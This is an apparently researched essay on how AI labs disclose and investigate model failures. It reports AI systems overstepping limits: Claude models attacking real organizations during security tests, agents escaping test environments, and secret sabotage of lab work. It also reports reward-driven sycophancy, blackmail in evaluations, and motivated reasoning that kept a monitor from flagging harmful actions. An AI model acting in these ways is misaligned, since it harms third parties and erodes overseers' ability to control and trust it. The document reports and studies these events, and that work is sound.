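The researchers first tried a more obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations. This reduced its average rate of misbehavior on three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also included ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma and asked for advice. They preferred this method because it was less likely to fix only the behavior that the test measured.

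According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. Kutasov and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never attempted blackmail afterwards, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic did not train later models on those scenarios, so their scores are better evidence of good behavior, although their training text may have included descriptions of the famous test.

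Models still misbehave in other ways. Lynch and colleagues tested 12 models in a fictional lab where the agent objected to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 of 20 runs. None of the Claude models did so secretly, but Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these numbers aren't a ranking of the models.

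The press again preferred the dramatic half of the explanation to the duller half, a shortage of training examples with tools. Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a post on X in which Anthropic traced the behavior to "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Anthropic added that its later training at the time had made the behavior neither worse nor better. Fortune (2026) opened its story with Elon Musk taking some of the blame.

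### How well publicity explains the disclosures

The GPT-4 story fits the advertising view well, because OpenAI left out details that would have made it less impressive. The Claude story fits less well, because Anthropic disclosed the model's instructions, its lack of alternatives and its preference for ethical means, and about a month later showed that rival models behaved similarly. A company that wanted the blackmail to advertise its own model's unusual power would have done better not to publish that comparison.

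The system card also included findings with no promotional value. Anthropic reported that early versions of the model would readily help plan terrorist attacks when prompted, and that the fixes included restoring a training dataset it had accidentally left out. Fear of the model might impress an investor, but the missing dataset only made the company look careless. Anthropic also published advice from an outside tester, Apollo Research, against deploying an early version at all, and admitted that it had addressed one problem too late in training to remove it.

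People who hold the advertising view can reply that frankness is also good marketing for a lab that sells itself as the safe choice. The backlash came mostly from users on social media, and business customers may have drawn a different conclusion. Khlaaf made a similar point when Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public in 2026. In an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, she said the decision served Anthropic's "safety first" image while preventing independent experts from checking its claims. Another expert in the article thought the claims appeared substantial. Khlaaf's criticism is strongest where outsiders can't run the test, and weaker for the blackmail study, whose code anyone could use.

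The reply also makes the view harder to test. If alarming findings advertise a lab's power, reassuring ones its safety, and embarrassing ones its honesty, then no disclosure could count against the view. The view is more useful as a reason to check what a lab has left out than as a theory of why labs publish.

The tests on rivals' models do less to weaken the charge of regulatory capture, since a danger common to every company's models is a better argument for regulation than a fault in one. But supporting the charge would require evidence about the rules that Anthropic supported and whom they would burden, and the blackmail study contains none. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of catastrophe causes the hype, since large companies probably owe their prominence to the power and resources they already have. It argues that such talk strengthens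 the case for regulating AI now, a conclusion that would please many of the academic critics and confirm Sacks's complaint.

### Evidence that would separate the views

The views lead to different expectations about how labs behave.

| View | Public cases should show | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Release exposes faults | Users report surprises soon after launch, and labs quickly fix those that drive customers away | Serious faults last for months because users like them or can't see them |
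| Race to the top | After one lab publishes a kind of finding, its rivals begin to publish the same kind | Rivals publish less after watching the backlash |
| Alarm as advertising | Labs publicize frightening abilities, omit deflating details and keep quiet about clumsy mistakes | Labs volunteer dull or embarrassing faults, even when disclosure brings lawsuits and subpoenas |
| Alarm as lobbying | Labs pair alarming findings with support for rules that burden small rivals most | Labs support rules that spare small companies and fall hardest on themselves |

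Labs usually publish system cards when they release a model, so a strange finding published at launch is poor evidence of whether the lab wants attention or is only completing routine documentation. Findings that a lab publishes between launches, when it has nothing new to sell, are better evidence of its motive.

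## Do launch dates override early warnings?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, although some of the company's own testers had said something was off. The updated model flattered people. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. OpenAI acknowledged in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

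Few other cases offer as much evidence about what a lab knew before a launch, because OpenAI explained its decision within days and reporters later interviewed its staff.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finishes training its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

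Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up a tenth of the total score, the frank answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.54. If approval makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.55. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever approval makes up more than a third of the total, so training can produce a flattering model even if nobody intends it.

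Before each launch, OpenAI ran the model on prepared test questions, checked its safety, had experienced staff talk with it in sessions they called "vibe checks", and A/B tested it with a small number of users. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its description of how models should behave, had a rule against it. Fortune quoted the document as saying that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

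The prepared tests generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new version, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the test results over the testers' impressions, a decision it described in its post-mortem as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its May 2 post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, and to block launches on "qualitative signals, even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

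### What OpenAI's staff knew

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The April version of ChatGPT, which staff called "HH", had stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and found it too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

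This seems to conflict with the post-mortem, in which OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but the people who approved the launch heard only that the model felt off. The warning would then have become vaguer as it moved up the organization, much as doubts about the shuttle's O-rings did. Alternatively, the post-mortem may have understated the warning. In June 2026, Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general had subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy, which might show which explanation is right.

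An earlier sign came in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but had not begun to look for psychological distress.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, and that ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day. It also reported that engineers kept relying on these signals for later updates although colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The passage appears in notes by ziyunli, in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. If the report is right, OpenAI had a specific warning about the likely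 cause as well as a vague one about the result.

### Pressure or the wrong measurements

None of these accounts mentions a fixed date that OpenAI would have missed by waiting. The company expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so a week's delay would probably have done little harm. The case is therefore a poor example of pressure from a launch date. The blogger Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks.

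The A/B test was also a weak check for this fault, because it measured users' approval and OpenAI had trained the model partly on that approval. A version that had learned to flatter people was likely to do well. The good result confirmed that the training had worked as designed, but it was little evidence that the design was sensible. Only the testers were judging the model by a different standard.

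Commercial pressure probably mattered earlier, when OpenAI decided what to measure. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that tracking how often people used the product was "controversial" when he introduced it in 2023, since researchers had cared more about impressive demonstrations. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important metric. OpenAI also needed billions of dollars from investors, and a growing audience helped justify its valuation. Because the company had already adopted a metric that investors would like, nobody had to overrule the testers that week to please an investor.

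OpenAI could have spent a few days checking what the testers meant, which would have been much less disruptive than abandoning the update. Sycophancy was a known risk, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI could defend its decision by arguing that most warnings are false alarms. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and how seriously to take the testers' unease depends on how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, which OpenAI has not published.

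Vocal users hated HH, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. But the version it restored, "GG", dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI quickly fixed the fault that users complained about but left a milder form of it in place, which supports the argument that markets correct only the faults customers notice and dislike. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though it did not attribute them all to one version.

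### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI did start testing for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

These figures need some care, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. A model trained on a score will usually do well on similar scores, which is how the thumbs-up signal misled the company in April. The tests on real traffic are better evidence, and so is an outside comparison by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford, who found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.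 In October 2025 OpenAI added evaluation sets for sensitive conversations, after working with more than 170 mental health experts.

It is harder to know whether OpenAI now blocks launches when its testers are uneasy but the numbers are good. OpenAI has not publicly identified an update that it stopped for that reason, but it may have stopped several, since a company has little reason to announce a version that no outsider saw. It has at least become more cautious about good results. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a note that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

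The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The memo he linked to set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The company again had a usage target that flattery could help it meet, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

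### Bing, Bard, Gemini and Grok

Deadlines are easier to see in the chatbot race of early 2023. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6. The next day, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology.

Microsoft's chatbot, known internally as Sydney, soon began threatening people. It also told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and he should leave his wife. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yet Microsoft had tested earlier versions in India and elsewhere. In November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney was rude and had told him that reporting it would be useless. No public evidence shows that anyone in charge of the launch read the complaint. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft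 to move more slowly and reduce the bizarre answers first.

Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, saying that very long sessions could confuse the model. It began loosening the limit within days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the episode also started a discussion inside OpenAI about how "misaligned models" might manipulate people. Despite the public failure and the internal discussion, OpenAI did not have a test for flattery ready two years later, when it released an update that made its model flatter users.

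In a short animation advertising Bard, the chatbot gave a wrong answer, that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004. Anyone who checked the answer before publishing it would have caught the mistake. Reuters pointed it out on February 8, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell almost 8% that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. Google said the error showed the importance of a testing program it was starting that week.

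The warnings about Bard were much more explicit than those about GPT-4o. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that one Google employee had called Bard a "pathological liar" in internal discussions, and that nearly 7,000 employees had viewed a colleague's message asking the company not to launch it. Staff who reviewed Bard's risks concluded that it wasn't ready. According to Bloomberg, the manager responsible for AI governance overruled them. She said she had added risks to their list and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited release. Google opened Bard to the public on March 21, calling it an experiment. Of these cases, Bard is the clearest example of overruling under competitive pressure. It also shows why such decisions can be hard to judge afterwards, since Bard gave many wrong answers but caused no known disaster.

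Google edited its next big demo, a December 2023 video that appeared to show its new model, Gemini, watching a person draw and commenting aloud in real time. Google disclosed beneath the video that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers. It did not say there that it had given the model still pictures and typed prompts, but confirmed this when a Bloomberg columnist asked. Allen Newell's rule that all fakery in a demo must be announced would have required Google to disclose the pictures and prompts too.

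In February 2024, users of Gemini's new image generator found that it drew Nazi-era German soldiers and America's founding fathers as people of many races. Google knew that image generators tend to draw mostly white people when a prompt doesn't specify race, and it had tuned Gemini to show more variety. Google said it hadn't allowed for prompts where variety was clearly wrong, and that the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. About three weeks after launch, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people, and it restored the feature for some users about six months later. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the failure mostly on a lack of thorough testing. No specific warning about these pictures has become public, so it seems more likely that Google didn't check for the problem than that it overruled a warning.

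xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already had a public warning. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, and promised to review such changes and monitor Grok around the clock. On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed an instruction that encouraged politically incorrect claims. It launched its next model, Grok 4, the following night.

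Days later, xAI apologized and traced the behavior to outdated code, active for 16 hours, that included instructions for Grok not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it answered. This suggested that the problem was in the instructions rather than the model, but the incident in May had already shown how much a change to instructions could affect Grok's behavior. It is unclear whether anyone at xAI objected to the July change beforehand, so the case is better evidence of weak checks than of a launch date overriding a warning.

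### From months of testing to days

The best evidence about a fixed date concerns the first version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders had set the date, and the company invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. Testers squeezed a new set of checks for catastrophic risks into one week, and one person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

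A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the checks, said a week had been enough, but he also said, "Let's not do it again." The team had rehearsed the tests for weeks and had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible plan because it let OpenAI act on a warning without canceling the launch, but it could only help with problems that a week of testing would reveal. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

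In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing time had shrunk further, based on interviews with eight people who had tested OpenAI's models as employees or outsiders. According to the summary in TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), they said they had six months to test GPT-4 before its 2023 release but now had just days to test a new model. Testers had found some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months. Some had less than a week to test o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One tester said that this was when the company should be "more cautious, not less", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

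OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also describes a dispute over testing "checkpoints", versions of a model that its developers are still changing. A former employee called the practice bad, while OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The argument about automation is fair for known dangers, since a computer can run a thousand prepared questions overnight, but weaker for surprises, because somebody first has to notice an odd answer and think of a new test.

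Most later testing windows have been short. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. According to figures from Anthropic's system cards, which the blogger miclchen collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the UK AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received a first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and declined to give a formal assessment because proper experiments would have taken too long.

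| Model and release | Who tested it | Time available | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Testers who spoke to the Financial Times | Six months | TechBriefly |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week | Sun Journal |
| o3, April 2025 | Some of OpenAI's testers | Less than a week | TechBriefly |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release | METR |
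| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Eight days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days | miclchen |

The rows show how little time can remain to act on a test result. The institute began testing Opus 4.5 on November 13 and worked for eight days, and Anthropic released the model on November 24. A problem found on the last day of testing would have left the company a few days to investigate it or move the release date. The rows don't measure a steady trend, because they mix in-house teams with outsiders and cover different kinds of tests.

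Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that by July 2026 some testers were again getting days instead of weeks to test a model. They often shared a single connection to the model, with usage limits, and the tests had become more expensive. Government testers now have access to more companies' models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. A 2026 US order also asked developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it, down from 90, but R&D World noted that the arrangement is voluntary.

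More time before a launch would not solve every problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behavior arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside testers to work inside the labs with the same access as employees. It has a stake in this proposal because it is preparing to do such work itself, but the attack did happen during testing, before any launch.

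### Late and missing system cards

In spring 2025, Google also published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1. Google said its first release was experimental, and OpenAI said its model was not at the frontier. In both cases, people could already use the model, but the company's own label determined what the public learned and when.

Researchers at the security firm SplxAI did some of the missing work. They tested GPT-4.1 with safety instructions written for the older GPT-4o, then with new ones that followed OpenAI's advice. The new instructions worked better, but the team told CyberScoop that getting them right took four to five hours. A less expert company would probably have reused its old instructions and exposed itself to new weaknesses. A lab that publishes a model card late may still have run the tests, but customers have to choose a model without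 seeing the results.

### The warnings that nobody hears about

All of these cases became public because something went wrong or somebody complained, so they are a poor guide to how often labs ignore warnings.

A reporter who investigates only failed launches may conclude that AI labs never listen to early warnings, even if they often do. Suppose labs prepare 100 launches, and testers voice a vague worry before 40 of them. The labs heed 20 of these worries and quietly fix or delay the model. They overrule the other 20, and four of those launches go badly in public. Three of the 60 launches that nobody worried about also go badly. The reporter will find four overruled warnings among the seven failures and none that a lab heeded. Yet in this invented example the labs listened half the time, and overruling the testers did no visible harm in 16 cases out of 20.

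The testers' worries in the example were also useful, even though most of the overruled ones came to nothing. Launches went wrong 20% of the time when the labs overruled a worry, and 5% of the time when nobody had worried. Working out the real percentages requires knowing about the launches that went well, too.

Warnings that labs heeded sometimes become public. OpenAI held back some of GPT-4o's audio and video features in 2024 to continue its safety work. Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said OpenAI's slowdown on Astra might be the first time a leading lab had publicly slowed a model because of cyber concerns. But the labs disclosed these examples themselves and had some reason to, since the examples make them look careful. Leaks are biased toward ignored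 warnings, because an employee whose warning led to a quiet fix has little reason to call a reporter.

Outside testers could fill some of the gap, but they depend on the labs for access. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. METR disclosed this at the top of its report. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side" because companies give access voluntarily.

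Courts and regulators can demand records that a lab would not volunteer. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that its agents had escaped their test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The court has not yet tested these claims. If the number is right, the incidents outsiders have been able to study are a small and probably unrepresentative share of the total.

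## Do labs look for the cause or only remove the symptom?

A lab that takes a strange behavior seriously can patch it, as Microsoft did in 2023 when it capped the length of Bing conversations, or look for the root cause. A patch is quicker and may be enough for a harmless oddity. But labs build new models partly from the data, reward signals and tools they used for old ones, so an undiscovered cause can produce the same behavior again.

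Labs can easily mistake a plausible story for a cause. A good explanation should let researchers predict where else the behavior will appear, and changing the supposed cause should change the behavior. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each described an investigation in enough detail for readers to apply both tests. OpenAI's concerned a silly habit and Anthropic's concerned attacks on real organizations. Both companies were reporting on their own work, and outsiders have confirmed only small parts of it.

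### The goblins

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's answers and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI thought this "did not look especially alarming" and apparently did not investigate further.

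Mentions of the creatures came back in greater numbers with GPT-5.4, and both users and staff noticed. This time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had instructions to be playful and to treat the world as complex and strange. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. It therefore produced about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT ((66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78). If the mentions had come from a general internet trend, they would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

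The personality's instructions explained some of this, but not why mentions of goblins kept increasing from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training. Its researchers compared answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures. If the tasks had differed, the higher scores might only have meant that some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, call for goblins and also tend to score well.

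A third of the mentions of goblins came from responses without the Nerdy personality, where that reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked the habit during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that it grew by nearly the same proportion in both. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins. The model then mentioned goblins more often, and OpenAI reused some of its answers as training examples, which strengthened the habit. When researchers searched the examples used to train GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

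If this explanation is right, the habit should also show up in reused training data and in models that never had the Nerdy personality, and it did. The evidence that removing the cause stops the habit is less complete. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's responses. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even without Nerdy. A better test would be a model trained from the start without the faulty reward or the goblin-filled examples, but OpenAI had no such model to report on when it published its account in April.

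### A patch that outsiders could read

Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI patched the model by adding a line to its standing instructions. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the line, which told the model never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question. People found the line within days of the release. The business professor Ethan Mollick posted about it on April 28, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

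Engadget thought OpenAI published because so many people were talking about the goblins. That seems likely, although the public didn't start this part of the inquiry, since OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality a month earlier. Outsiders could ask about the patch because it was a plain English sentence that anyone could read. If OpenAI had suppressed the goblins with more training, nobody outside would have seen how. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, so users could bring the goblins back.

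OpenAI understandably let the matter drop in November, since the goblins did almost no harm and the researchers had other things to study. But a 175% rise multiplies the rate by 2.75, so three models in a row with the same rise would have made goblins about 21 times as common. More importantly, the goblins were evidence that a reward signal was favoring something its designers hadn't intended, and that the effect was spreading beyond the setting where the reward applied. A misjudged reward signal had helped make GPT-4o flatter its users only seven months before. OpenAI missed the problem in its training for several months because it judged the goblins by how much harm they did.

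OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline or a launch as a reason for stopping in November, so the case is poor evidence that launch pressure keeps labs from investigating. But the pace of releases did affect what OpenAI could do with its findings. By the time its researchers understood what caused the goblins in one model, the next was already in training with the same fault.

### Claude's attacks on real systems

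On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Two days later, prompted by the disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests for anything similar. It found signs of trouble and stopped all its security tests the same day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published an account on July 30.

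The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told Claude that the network was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Three Claude models attacked three real organizations. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted data from one company. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The third, an internal research model, stopped when it identified its target as real.

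The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything either.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its test. On this reading, somebody had left a connection open, and Claude had attacked real systems because it believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were part of the exercise. But Anthropic also wrote that the distinction between the two kinds of failure was not perfectly sharp, and that Mythos 5 had fallen short of ideal behavior whatever it believed. A press article, *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during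 supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026), gave the simpler version, summarizing Anthropic's position as "a containment failure", in contrast to what OpenAI's models had done.

Anthropic revised this explanation twice in the next six weeks, first in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) and then in a much longer assessment on September 9.

| | July 30 | August 31 | September 9 |
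|---|---|---|---|
| Records searched | 141,006 test runs | Recent internal tests, for escapes and faulty setups | About 481 million transcripts |
| Incidents in Anthropic's own tests | Three | Three | Four |
| Explanation | Closer to an operational failure | An operational failure, plus "motivated reasoning" and recklessness | A configuration error that exposed biased reasoning and recklessness |
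| Cause in training | None offered | Flawed training tasks suspected | No single root cause found |

Anthropic found the fourth incident by accident. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a batch that the July search had missed. One transcript recorded an attack in January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* explains that the model had accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to quit, but couldn't because of a flaw in the test. It carried on and gained access to a real system. Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the others, largely because the model tried to stop.

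Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four is mildly reassuring, because a search with an independent 50% chance of catching each incident would find all four only about 6% of the time (0.5^4). But four is a small number, and Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like, so the search could have missed an unfamiliar kind.

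### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

The July explanation was that Claude attacked real systems because it mistook them for a simulation. If so, evidence that the systems were real should have made it stop. Anthropic tested this on the Mythos 5 transcript, which worried it most, by restarting the model from chosen points and editing its input.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its package, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of runs without realistic evidence and 88% with it. But it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, the model stopped publishing the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

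In another experiment, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. The model could evidently recognize the real internet, but it rarely did so during the task.

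Anthropic called this biased reasoning, meaning that the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It called the second problem recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. The researchers suspect that the model continued largely because it had already started.

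These experiments are limited because Anthropic used AI models to grade many of the results, and because the restarted runs began with harmful steps already in the record, which may have encouraged more of them. The researchers found no evidence that Mythos 5 was knowingly lying in its reasoning, and no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise. The operational failure was also a cause, since none of the attacks could have happened if the machines had been offline as intended.

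A separate incident suggests that the open connection isn't the whole explanation, though. In late July the UK AI Security Institute ran security tests in which it deliberately gave the models internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 actions outside the permitted limits, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Some of these tests were also faulty, because their instructions ruled out the only intended solution. But nobody had told the models that the internet was unreachable, so they couldn't have been misled about that.

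### What speed did to the first explanation

Anthropic blames haste for both of its July mistakes. It wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it had AI agents search the records, and they missed a batch. It also relied on Claude's written reasoning to work out what Claude believed. In September, it wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when their only basis was what Claude had said.

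Moving fast had benefits. The organizations learned of the attacks four days after the search began and could start repairs, and other labs had a reason to check their own records while the subject was fresh. But both benefits came from reporting what had happened, so Anthropic could have published the same facts on July 30 and said that it didn't yet know the cause.

Haste also doesn't explain why the first account favored the company. The July post put most of the blame on a faulty setup, contrasted this with OpenAI's incident, and ended with "cautious optimism". But it also included evidence for a harsher reading. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then found reasons to dismiss the concern. Claude had also written the milder explanation in the transcripts, where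 anyone at Anthropic who wanted it to be true could have found it.

A more innocent explanation is that a persuasive transcript misleads whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and observations, the monitor flagged about 50%. Commercial or reputational interests can't explain why the monitor missed so much when Claude's reasoning was included. Hurried investigators could have been misled in the same way, so their mistake can be explained without self-interest, although self-interest may still have played a part.

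Anthropic published the correction, which was less flattering and much more detailed than the July version. A lab that cared only about its image could have left the July version in place, since few outsiders had the evidence to challenge it. But Anthropic was about to give METR the transcripts, and METR might have reached the harsher conclusion first.

### Looking for the cause in the training

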